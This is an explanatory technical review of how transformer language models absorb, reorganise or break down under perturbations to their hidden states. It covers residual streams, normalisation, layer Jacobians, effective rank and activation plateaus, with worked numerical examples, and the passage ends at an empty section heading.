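# How transformer language models respond to perturbed hidden states: absorption and reorganisation

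## What it means to perturb a hidden state, and what can happen next

Transformer language models, which underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into vectors (long lists of numbers), pass them through a stack of layers, and predict what comes next. The vectors are stored in computer memory, so a researcher with access to the model can pause the calculation partway, change one vector by a known amount, let the rest run, and compare the result with an undisturbed run on the same text. The difference between the two runs can disappear over the following layers, or grow until the disturbed run is computing something else. Researchers use such experiments to find out how much disturbance a model's internal computation can withstand and which internal differences affect its output.

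### From text to a prediction

The model first splits text into tokens, which are often smaller than words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each token then gets a vector of fixed length, which is 1,024 numbers in the small research model Pythia-410M and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer.

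A layer has two working parts. Attention brings information into a token's state from the states of earlier tokens, never later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that transforms each token's state on its own. Neither part overwrites the state. Each computes a vector and adds it on:

x_{i+1} = x_i + Attn_i + MLP_i

Here x_i is the state entering layer i. *BlockCert* (2025) gives this as the typical form, but it is slightly oversimplified. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that in GPT-2, Phi and Llama models the MLP works on the state that attention has already updated, while in Pythia models attention and the MLP run in parallel.

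When the formula is applied layer after layer, the state is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that every layer has added since. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They also observe that what a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it, and they found hints that some neurons and attention heads remove a component by reading it in and writing out its negative.

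This sets the baseline for everything that follows. A vector that a researcher slips into the stream does not fade with distance the way a ripple does. Write δ for the injected difference, and u_k and u′_k for what layer k adds in the clean and the perturbed run. Further up the stack the two runs differ by

δ + Σ (u′_k − u_k)

and the first term never shrinks. For the runs to come back together, later layers have to add something different from what they would otherwise have added, and that something has to point against δ.

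Before each attention or MLP block, the model normalises the state by making a rescaled copy for the block to work on. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift; RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes LayerNorm geometrically as flattening states onto a plane and then stretching or shrinking them all to the same length. Only the copy is rescaled, so the state in the stream keeps its length. If a researcher doubles a state, the next block therefore receives practically the same input as before, but what it adds is half as large relative to the doubled state.

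The length of the hidden state also drifts without any intervention. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that repeated addition tends to lengthen the state with depth, unless the updates systematically point against it. Many papers leave normalisation out of their formulas. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) justify this on the ground that, for a fixed input, normalisation is close to multiplication by a constant. But a perturbation experiment changes the input, so the constant changes too.

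After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final state at each position in the text into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. To write a reply, the model picks a token using the probabilities at the last position, appends it to the text, and runs again. Some newer designs depart from the simple sum. *DepthBench* (2026) describes models with several parallel residual streams, and others that use attention to mix the states of earlier layers. This account applies to the standard design, which most research has studied.

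### Designing a perturbation

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a hidden state. Specifying one means choosing the layer, the token position, the direction in the vector space, the size (or dose), and whether to make the change once or repeatedly.

Perturbation experiments can differ substantially in design. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, change the state at layer 2, usually at the last token of a five-token prompt, and measure the effect at the second-to-last layer. Some of their directions are random. Others come from averaging the difference between matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", which gives a candidate for the model's own gender direction. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, disturb every token position at once, at each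 layer from 8 to 15. The results are hard to compare because in the second design attention has no undisturbed token to draw on, and each of these layers adds another disturbance before the effect of the last one has faded.

The simplest way to make the change is to add a vector:

h → h + αv

with v the direction and α the dose. Addition usually alters both the length of the state and the way it points. To hold the length fixed, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate instead:

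a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d⊥

Here a is the original state, ‖a‖ is its length (its norm), α is the angle of rotation, and d⊥ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to a. A rotation of 0° leaves the state unchanged, and a rotation of 90° removes the original direction completely. A rotated state has a normal length, but it may still be off-distribution, meaning that ordinary text would not produce it.

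Cosine similarity can set the size of the same rotation, and *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses it that way as a control. Its main experiment copies hidden states from one run into another, which can lead Llama 3.1 8B to the right answer on school mathematics problems. When a random vector of the same length replaced the copied state, the model still reached the right answer in roughly a fifth of the cases where copying had worked. Without that control, a researcher would have credited the state's content with an effect that comes partly from disturbing the model at all.

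The bluntest way to perturb a hidden state is to replace it outright. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) "teleport" the state to points on a grid and track where it goes from there. They acknowledge that such a crude change may not reveal how a model responds to subtler ones.

A worked example makes the sizes concrete. Take a state of norm 10 and rotate it by 30°. The straight-line distance it moves is ‖a‖ · √(2(1 − cos α)), which comes to 10 × √(2 × 0.134) = 5.18. Suppose that at some later layer the two runs differ by only 1.3. The recovery fraction, the share of the initial difference that has disappeared, is then

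1 − 1.3 / 5.18 = 0.75

or 75%. Had the researcher added a vector of length 5.18 at right angles to the state, the state would have grown to 11.26 and turned by about 27°. Along the state's own direction, the same addition would have stretched it to 15.18 without turning it at all. All of these are perturbations of size 5.18.

The recovery fraction has no lower bound. In Pythia-410M, Vardhan and Teja's rotations of size 5 grew into differences of 123.8 by the final layer, which is a recovery fraction of about −24. Part of that growth comes from the repeated injections.

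### Measuring the gap between two runs

The distance in the worked example is the L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors. It measures how far the state moved, but not whether the change matters. To address this problem, Vardhan and Teja compared rotations and stretches that moved the state by exactly the same L2 distance. At a distance of 1.0, rotation raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by 0.368 and stretching raised it by 0.009, a ratio of 42.9 on their unrounded figures. They found different patterns in models with RMSNorm, so the ratio doesn't apply to all models, but L2 distance alone still doesn't show how much a change matters.

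Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so it doesn't detect pure stretching. In the same experiments, stretches of size 5 cut accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, even though they leave the cosine at exactly 1 where they are applied. Rotations of the same size lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

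Growth of the residual stream can make both measures suggest recovery even when no layer has cancelled any of the perturbation. Suppose the difference between the two runs stays at 5.18 while the state's norm grows from 10 to 40. Relative to the norm, the difference falls from 52% to 13%, which looks like 75% recovery. The cosine also moves back towards 1, because both runs have added the same large vector.

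*Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the difference between the perturbed and clean states at each layer by the norm of the clean state there. This corrects for the larger norms of late states, which make absolute errors in late layers look large. The paper then divides the relative difference at the last layer by the relative difference at the point of injection, and counts values below 1 as absorption and values above 1 as amplification. The absolute difference shows whether later layers removed the perturbation, while the relative difference is closer to how much of it the next block will receive after normalisation. Reporting only one of them therefore leaves some doubt about what happened to the perturbation.

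The third common measure ignores the inside of the model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two next-token distributions, P from the clean run and Q from the perturbed one:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P · log(P/Q)

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If the clean run gives two candidate tokens 90% and 10%, and the perturbed run gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms), even though the favourite token is the same. Lad and colleagues accordingly report KL alongside the share of cases in which the top token stays put. What KL misses is any internal difference that does not reach the prediction at the position under test. Nor does it separate a change for the worse from a change for the better.

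Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, say that spaces like these have no canonical distance, and they use several distances at once, which seems like the right approach.

### Absorption, reorganisation and breakdown

We can use these measures to define three possible outcomes. In absorption, the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs shrinks downstream until states and outputs are close to normal. In reorganisation, the perturbed run settles into a different but still orderly pattern of states. In breakdown, the perturbed run loses its orderly structure and the output degenerates.

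The word "orderly" in those definitions is vague, but an experiment in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) makes it more concrete. A looped model sends its states through the same block of layers several times before producing output, and the experimenters injected noise of increasing amplitude. In one set of runs with a looped model called Ouro, the internal states changed little up to amplitude 1, began to change substantially between 1 and 2, and from 4 upwards were in what the paper calls a "completely different internal state". These states still had structure. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, passes three to six resembled one another at 0.93 to 0.98 on a similarity index where 1 is a perfect match, much as in clean runs. The second pass had become a distinct stage, matching the later ones at only 0.49 to 0.63. This shows that the geometry of the states reorganised,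 but the index doesn't measure whether the new pattern computes anything useful.

Breakdown is easier to recognise. When Lad and colleagues deleted a model's first layer, or swapped it with the second, the predictions had very high entropy, meaning the probability was spread thinly across the vocabulary. It would also count as breakdown if a model kept predicting the same token.

A fourth possibility is that the difference stays small without shrinking, growing or affecting the output. This is expected given what Elhage and colleagues observe about the residual stream. The stream has thousands of dimensions, and a small vector in directions that later layers barely use will persist to the last layer. An experimenter who checks only the output will mistake this for absorption.

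Absorption and reorganisation are not a standard pair of terms. Jing and colleagues use "absorption" in this sense, while Fernando and Guitchounts write of "self-correcting" and "attractor-like" trajectories. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use "activation plateaus" for regions around a natural state where perturbations change later states little. When the perturbation removes a component, the usual term is "self-repair". Reorganisation has no settled name; "bifurcation", "divergence" and "escape" each cover part of it. The "feature absorption" that Barez and colleagues discuss is an unrelated fault in sparse autoencoders, which are tools for extracting concepts from activations.

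### The state and the output are separate questions

Whether the internal state returns and whether the output stays the same are two questions, and every combination of answers is possible.

| | Output nearly unchanged | Output changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal difference mostly gone** | Absorption | A small remainder tips a close decision |
| **Internal difference persists or grows** | Hidden difference, or a new internal pattern with the same answer | Reorganisation or breakdown |

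Mistakes happen in the off-diagonal cells. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the model from outside by rewording multiple-choice questions, and tracked the resulting difference between hidden states. Two rewordings could both displace the state a long way while only one changed the answer.

They also give a short proof that the size of a difference and how much it has grown are not enough to determine whether the model's answer changes. In the worked example, suppose the model favours the right answer by a margin of 1.0, and the margin falls one for one as the state moves in one direction. If the leftover difference of 1.3 points in that direction, the margin falls to −0.3 and the answer flips, despite the 75% recovery. If the difference is at right angles to that direction, the margin stays at 1.0, as it would even for a difference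 of 13 if the relation stayed linear.

Looking at only one position can also mislead. Hu and colleagues stress that the last token's state also depends on other positions. If the clean state is restored at the last token, a difference can still return in later layers, because attention draws on other positions that the rewording changed.

### Depth and time

In this literature, "later" can mean later layers within a single pass through the model or later tokens in the text it is generating. Jaca and colleagues call the first path vertical and the second horizontal. Along the vertical path, each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step, and the path ends after a few dozen layers. Along the horizontal path, the same model runs again for each token until the reply ends. Borrowed terms such as "attractor" and "chaos" fit the horizontal path more naturally, since they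 normally describe a system that repeats one rule.

Even if a perturbation fades over later layers, it can still affect later tokens. A single change at one token cannot affect earlier tokens, but every later token can draw on the altered state through attention. Repeated changes can also accumulate. *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) reports an experiment that pushed the hidden state at every generation step and measured how repetitive the text became. Across 36 combinations of direction, strength and sampling temperature (a setting for how random the choice of token is), the change in behaviour had a correlation of 0.842 with the shift at later steps along the tracked internal coordinate, but only 0.199 with the immediate shift, so a measurement taken right after the push would have predicted very little of the change.

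As the model generates text, the perturbed run may emit a token that differs from the clean run's. This event, called token branching here, can happen over time but not between layers. After it, the two runs process different texts, so the distance between their states includes the ordinary effect of different words.

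## How each part of a transformer layer changes a small perturbation

A perturbation must pass through the remaining layers before it can change the emitted token. If a perturbation δ to a layer's input is small enough, the layer's output changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the layer's Jacobian. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output number changes with the j-th input number. For one token passing through one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix has nearly 17 million entries.

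A Jacobian J stretches some directions and shrinks others. Its singular values are the stretching factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. The largest, called the spectral norm, is the worst case. The squared stretch averaged over all directions is ‖J‖_F²/D, where ‖J‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of J and D is the number of dimensions. These two measures can differ a lot. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction tenfold and maps the 99 directions perpendicular to it to zero has a spectral norm of 10 but an average squared stretch of only 1.

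Jaca and colleagues measured these quantities separately for each part of the layers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. They repeated the layer-level work on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and found qualitatively identical results.

### The feed-forward block

The MLP in these models multiplies its input by two matrices, uses one result to gate the other, and multiplies the product by a third matrix:

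MLP(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and SiLU is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and mostly blocks negative ones. The Jacobian has two terms:

J = W_down [ diag(s) W_up + diag(d) W_gate ]

The vector s holds the current gate values, and d measures how sensitive the result is to changes in the gates. A perturbation is therefore scaled by the current gate values and also changes those values.

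In the DeepSeek model, the spectral norm of this Jacobian exceeded 1 at every layer. The average squared stretch exceeded 1 in all but the first few layers, and both measures rose towards the end of the stack. Jaca and colleagues predicted the average fairly well using only the overall size of the three weight matrices and the typical size of s and d. The prediction was least accurate in the second and third layers, where a few unusual tokens raised the measured average. Since s and d depend on the token, the same weights can stretch a perturbation a lot for one token and much less for another.

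### Attention

An attention head computes, for each token, a weighted average of vectors drawn from that token and earlier ones. A perturbation can change the vectors or the weights. If X holds the states of all tokens, A the attention weights, and W_V and W_O the head's value and output matrices, the change in the head's output is

δY = A (δX) W_V W_O + (δA) X W_V W_O

The first term mixes perturbations across tokens. The weights in each row of A are nonnegative and sum to 1, so averaging alone cannot give a token a larger perturbation than the largest one among the tokens it attends to. Any growth at a single token must come from W_V W_O. The total perturbation over the whole text can still increase, because many later tokens can each receive part of the same perturbation.

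The second term is routing, in which the perturbation changes which tokens the head attends to. Its strength depends on how evenly the head spreads its attention. If a head splits its attention equally between two tokens, the Jacobian of the softmax that sets the weights reaches its maximum norm of 0.5. At a split of 99% to 1%, the norm is about 0.02, so a small perturbation barely shifts the weights. Jaca and colleagues found that the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how spread out they are, stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum, so routing was active throughout.

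They also estimated the spectral norm of attention across the whole text. It exceeded 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. This norm measures the largest amplification of any perturbation, including coordinated changes to every token, so a change to one hidden state will usually be amplified less.

### Normalisation

Both blocks work on a normalised copy of the state. For RMSNorm without its learned scale, the Jacobian is

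J_RMS = (√D / ‖x‖) · (I − x xᵀ / ‖x‖²)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The bracket is a projection: it deletes the part of the perturbation that is parallel to the state x and keeps the rest. The factor in front then divides what is left by the state's root-mean-square size.

A four-dimensional example shows both steps. The vector x = (3, 4, 0, 0) has length 5. Adding 0.5 to its first entry creates a perturbation with a component of length 0.3 parallel to x and one of length 0.4 perpendicular to it. The projection removes the parallel component. The factor √4/5 = 0.4 shrinks the perpendicular component, so the next block receives a perturbation of length 0.16.

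In real models, the formula also includes a learned scale, which multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, and a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives this exact version. LayerNorm also deletes any change that shifts all coordinates equally (*Transforming Rank*, 2026).

Jaca and colleagues describe normalisation as the "folding" that counteracts the stretching in the other blocks. The projection contributes little to this when the perturbation is random, because in the DeepSeek model's 1,536 dimensions a random vector has on average only 1/1,536 of its squared length along the state. The rescaling accounts for nearly all of the effect on random noise, and the projection matters mainly for perturbations that stretch or shrink the state itself.

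The strength of the rescaling depends on how long the states have become. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, measured growth of about 32% per layer over the first ten layers of Qwen2-14B and about 8% per layer over most of the rest. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, derive upper bounds on the average size of the numbers in the final state, which depend on where the model normalises. When models normalise only the input to each block, the bound is exponential in depth, even with the usual penalty on large weights. When they also normalise each block's output, as OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do, the bound is linear.

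A block can therefore lengthen a perturbation when measured alone and still have a modest effect on the residual stream. Suppose a state has a root-mean-square size of 10 and the MLP triples the length of the perturbation it receives. After normalisation, that perturbation is a tenth of its original length, so the change the MLP adds to the stream is only 0.3 times as long as the original perturbation.

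### The residual connection

The layer adds the block's output to the state it started from, so the Jacobian of the whole step is I + J_F, where J_F covers normalisation and the block together. The identity part preserves even the parallel component that normalisation hid from the block. The length of the new perturbation follows from

‖(I + J_F)δ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖J_F δ‖² + 2 δᵀJ_F δ

Only the last term can be negative. If δ has length 1 and the block responds with a vector of length 0.5, the result has length 1.5 when the response points along δ, about 1.12 when it is at right angles to δ, and 0.5 when it points opposite to δ.

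Some layers respond by opposing the perturbation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's. To find out which parts the next layer cancels, they computed its Jacobian in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the symmetric part, which determines δᵀJ_F δ. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer cancels the perturbation's component along the corresponding eigenvector, 0 means that it leaves the component alone, and a positive value means that it reinforces it.

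They then looked at the fifty directions in which the earlier layer had written most strongly. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5 where the two layers opposed each other, and had a single peak at 0 where they did not. So the later layer removes some of what the earlier one wrote and strengthens other parts, rather than weakening all of it. When the experimenters scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down, the opposition strengthened or weakened almost in proportion, which is good evidence that the later layer is responding to the earlier one.

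Even when the symmetric part has an eigenvalue of −1, a perturbation may remain, because the layer can cancel the original component while writing a new one at right angles to it. The symmetric part leaves out this new component, which is large in early layers.

### Following a perturbation through the whole stack

Jaca and colleagues also followed small but finite perturbations through complete layers, starting from points at a fixed distance r from a single token's vector. The difference between runs grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle layers, and shrank in the last ones. They interpret the late contraction as the model committing to a next token, though the experiment doesn't test this.

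In the middle layers, the size of the difference followed a power law in r with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007, so it was almost proportional to r. This proportionality failed at very small r because of rounding, since the 16-bit arithmetic could represent numbers between 0.5 and 1 only in steps of about 0.0005. The difference levelled off with depth, which is distinct from an activation plateau, where later states change little as r increases.

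Researchers often express growth of this kind as a Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic growth per step of a tiny perturbation as the number of steps goes to infinity. A positive exponent means exponential growth, which is one sign of chaos. As Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, a transformer has finitely many layers, so the limit does not exist. They use finite-time exponents instead:

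χ_i(T) = (1/T) ln s_i(T)

where s_i(T) is a singular value of the Jacobian across T layers. Tenfold growth over 28 layers gives an exponent of about 0.08. This is a convenient way to report tenfold growth, but it cannot by itself establish that the model is chaotic.

Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied attention blocks applied repeatedly. They found that normalisation constrains the Jacobian's spectrum, and that good performance was associated with Lyapunov exponents near the boundary between growth and decay. Their analysis leaves out two parts of ordinary language models, the MLP blocks and the mask that hides later tokens.

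Li and colleagues define a similar "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" and report nearly the opposite of the depth profile in the DeepSeek model, with perturbations converging in shallow layers and diverging in deep ones. Their evidence is too weak to count against the profile that Jaca and colleagues found. It comes from one model, the displayed results use the single sentence "Cats are animals", and each perturbation changes one coordinate of one token. They also classify each output coordinate separately, as convergent if it changes by less than the original perturbation. A perturbation can therefore be convergent in every coordinate and still grow overall. If each of the 5,120 coordinates changes by 2% of the original perturbation, the total change is 1.43 times as long as that perturbation.

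### Funnelling into a few directions

Layers change a perturbation's direction as well as its size. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports exact layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, computed at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia text samples. Early layers mostly rotate perturbations. In late layers, the identity part of the Jacobian makes up more of the total, so perturbations rotate less. In the DeepSeek model, by contrast, MLP stretching rose towards the end. The rescaling of increasingly long hidden states may reconcile the two findings.

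To follow a perturbation from layer ℓ to the end of Llama, they multiplied the Jacobians of the layers in between:

P_ℓ = J_31 · · · J_ℓ

They then asked how many directions carry a substantial share of the output. Their measure is the effective rank:

p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²,  effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Here the σ_i are the singular values of the product, and p_i is the share of the total squared stretch, or energy, in direction i. For example, two directions with singular values 3 and 1 have energy shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so the effective rank is exp(0.095 + 0.230) = 1.38, compared with 2 if the shares were equal.

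In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the full stack of 32 layers. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for the full stack. The full stack therefore maps perturbations in many different directions mostly onto a few directions.

Training accounts for much of this. OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from the course of training, so Fernando and Guitchounts could run the same analysis on the network with its initial random weights. The effective rank of the full stack fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it, a factor of about eight, though the paper calls it two orders of magnitude. The untrained network's last layer alone had an effective rank of about 4,006, but the gap between that figure and 326 is not reliable evidence that stacking random layers also funnels perturbations strongly. For the multi-layer products in OLMo and Llama, the calculation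 kept only the 512 largest singular values, which capped the effective rank at 512, while the 4,006 comes from a complete decomposition. The same limit applies to Llama's 436, and the true value for that layer may be a good deal higher.

### What removing the non-normal part does

Fernando and Guitchounts next tested which property of the Jacobians causes the funnelling. A matrix is normal if its eigenvectors, the directions that it only scales, can be chosen at right angles to one another. (The scaling factors may be complex numbers, which stand for rotation.) For a normal matrix the eigenvalues give the whole account of stretching. For a non-normal one they can mislead badly, as in this example:

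M = [ 0.5  4 ]
  [ 0  0.5 ]

M can lengthen a vector even though both its eigenvalues are 0.5. It sends (0, 1) to (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long, and the vector doesn't become shorter than it was at the start until the sixth application of M. The off-diagonal 4 makes M non-normal and puts nearly all the energy in one direction, so the effective rank is 1.002. If that entry were 0, M would halve every vector and have an effective rank of 2.

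A procedure called Schur decomposition splits any square matrix in this way:

J = Q (Λ + N) Q*

Λ holds the eigenvalues, N holds the non-normal part, and Q and its conjugate transpose Q* change the coordinates without changing any lengths. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied N by a factor c in every layer, left Λ, Q and Q* unchanged, and recomputed the product.

| Effective rank of the full stack | N removed (c = 0) | As trained (c = 1) | N doubled (c = 2) |
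|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing the non-normal part, N, raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models but made hardly any difference in untrained OLMo. The structure of N mattered as well as its size, since replacing N in Llama with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to about 216. The paper concludes that removing N "largely" dissolves the bottleneck. That seems a little strong for Llama, where the effective rank after removal was 45, still only about 1% of the 4,096 available directions.

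Fernando and Guitchounts computed these Jacobians by passing each token's state through an isolated layer with no other tokens present, unlike in an ordinary run. A lone token attends only to itself whatever its state, so the routing term is exactly zero. The Jacobians are exact for that setup, but they omit the part of attention that Jaca and colleagues consider the source of its state-dependent amplification.

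The Schur test also starts from Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 samples. Ostrow and colleagues prove that an average can have very different singular values from the matrices being averaged, and they observe large differences in four language models. Suppose one text stretches two directions by 3 and 1, and another stretches them by 1 and 3. Each Jacobian has an effective rank of 1.38, but their average stretches both directions by 2 and has an effective rank of 2. Averaging can also lower the effective rank, when responses of opposite sign cancel. The figure of about seven directions is therefore not a count for any particular text. Some funnelling is probably still real. Fernando and Guitchounts cite James Golden (2025), who found an even stronger collapse in Llama 3.2 3B using a different linearisation, with the nonlinear parts frozen at their values during a run.

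### Relative suppression is not shrinkage

Effective rank depends only on each singular value's share of the total, so funnelling is not evidence of absorption. Singular values of 30 and 10 give the same shares as 3 and 1, or 0.3 and 0.1. The effective rank is 1.38 in all three cases, although both directions grow at least tenfold in the first and both shrink in the last. A low effective rank means that most directions come out small compared with the strongest ones, but they may be larger or smaller than when they went in. Fernando and Guitchounts encourage readers to confuse the two when they write that of Llama's 4,096 input directions "only about seven survive".

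In the Schur test, concentration and growth occurred together. As the experimenters restored the non-normal part, the product's effective rank fell and its overall size (the square root of its total energy) rose by several orders of magnitude. The small matrix M behaves the same way.

Whether a random perturbation grows or shrinks depends on how strongly the stack amplifies the favoured directions. A stack might, for example, pass exactly seven of 4,096 directions with equal gain and delete everything else. Typically about 4% of a random perturbation's length lies within those seven directions, so the perturbation would grow if the gain exceeded about 24 and shrink if the gain were lower. Effective rank alone therefore can't show whether the model absorbed the perturbation, and an experimenter also has to measure the difference between the runs.

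### Where the linear account stops

A Jacobian describes the response at one point. It predicts that a perturbation ten times larger will produce ten times the response, and that the opposite perturbation will produce exactly the opposite response. How far these predictions stay accurate has to be measured. The near-proportional opposition that Patrawala and colleagues measured held while they scaled the previous layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size. Beyond that, the next layer starts to lose its capacity to correct, which can't be predicted from a Jacobian taken at the original state. The exponent of 0.993 comes from very small perturbations of a token's vector, so it can't be used to predict the response to rotations of 30° or more.

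Normalisation alone stops the output from changing in proportion to the perturbation. In a simplified example, a state of length 10 is rescaled to length 1, and the perturbation is at right angles to the state. For a perturbation of length 1, the derivative predicts that the normalised state will move by 0.100, and it actually moves by 0.0996. For a perturbation of length 20, the derivative predicts a movement of 2.0, but the actual movement is 1.05. However large the perturbation becomes, the normalised state can never move by more than about 1.41, because it can turn only as far as the perturbation's direction.

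The MLP's gates and the attention weights can produce the opposite error, where the derivative underestimates the effect of a larger perturbation. A perturbation too small to open a gate may have almost no effect, while a larger one in the same direction opens it and changes what the layer computes. The derivative at the starting point can then be close to zero, and it doesn't indicate how large a perturbation is needed to cause the change.

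## Flat responses, sudden changes and sensitive directions

Researchers increase the size of a perturbation in small steps, rerun the remaining layers each time and plot how far the result moves, to find how large the perturbation must be before the model computes something else. Around natural states, meaning hidden states the model computes from real text, the curve often starts almost flat and then rises steeply. The flat stretch is called the activation plateau.

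### Plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described the effect in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They took the last token's state after the first layer, rotated it in random directions without changing its length, and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started instead from artificial states, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, the divergence rose immediately.

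A rotation of 40° is a large perturbation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical length of about 56 for states at this point in GPT-2 small, so the rotation moves a state by about 38. The model therefore tolerates a random displacement nearly as large as the distance between two unrelated natural states, which is about 40 to 50. Heimersheim and Mendel cautioned that the comparison with artificial states might show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

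Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one natural state to another instead of in a random direction. Given the last-token states A and B of two prompts, they ran the first prompt with its state replaced by

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final state moved as a share of its movement at α = 1. When one prompt ended in "the street was very" and the other in "the street was in", the curve was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between them. When the endings were "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was close to a straight line. They interpret this as evidence of stable regions, with dissimilar prompts in different regions and similar prompts in the same one.

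They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with between half a billion and 7 billion parameters. The steepest part of the curve was steeper in larger models, and in OLMo it also became steeper during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines even though their states followed the same kind of straight path from A to B, so the path's geometry can't be the main cause of the jump. The geometry could produce some steepness, because if A and B have equal length and lie at right angles, the midpoint is 29% shorter than either, and the state's direction turns twice as fast there as at the ends.

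The regions are large. Hundreds or thousands of MLP gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign along a path that crossed a single boundary, so most individual gate changes leave the model's overall response much the same.

These curves are consistent with both absorption and reorganisation. After a small move within a region, the final state stays close to normal, as it would under absorption. Past the region's edge, the final state resembles one that a different text would produce, so the model has reorganised into another orderly state rather than broken down. An experiment that tests several perturbation sizes along one direction can find both outcomes, while an experiment that tests only one size would find just one of them.

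### How the layers build a plateau

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb an early layer and measure near the end because plateaus become more pronounced with more layers in between. This finding comes from Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), who gradually moved the last token's state in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, from its value for one text to its value for another. Each successive layer flattened the two ends of the curve a little more and made the rise between them steeper.

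Shinkle and Heimersheim then froze either the attention blocks or the MLPs. At every layer, they replaced the block's output with its average over the whole path, so that it could no longer respond to the perturbation. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, while freezing the MLPs eliminated the plateaus. A version of the model without LayerNorm still had plateaus, but it was fine-tuned from an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so they may have formed before LayerNorm was removed. The MLP Jacobians were largest at the point on the path where the final state changed fastest.

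Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) also observed, in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, that the MLPs do most of the correcting in newer models. Any cancellation of the injected difference within a plateau must therefore come mainly from the MLPs.

A toy calculation shows how many slight corrections can add up to a sharp boundary. Let t be the state's position on the path from A (t = 0) to B (t = 1), and suppose that every layer moves it to

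f(t) = (t + 3t² − 2t³) / 2

This function moves positions below 0.5 towards A and positions above 0.5 towards B. One layer moves 0.3 only to 0.258, but eight layers move it to 0.015, so a perturbation that stops short of the boundary at 0.5 mostly disappears. The same eight layers move 0.45 to 0.23 and 0.55 to 0.77, leaving these two states more than five times as far apart as they started. Real layers differ from one another and work in thousands of dimensions, so this example illustrates the mechanism but is not a model of GPT-2.

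### Flat and linear at the same time

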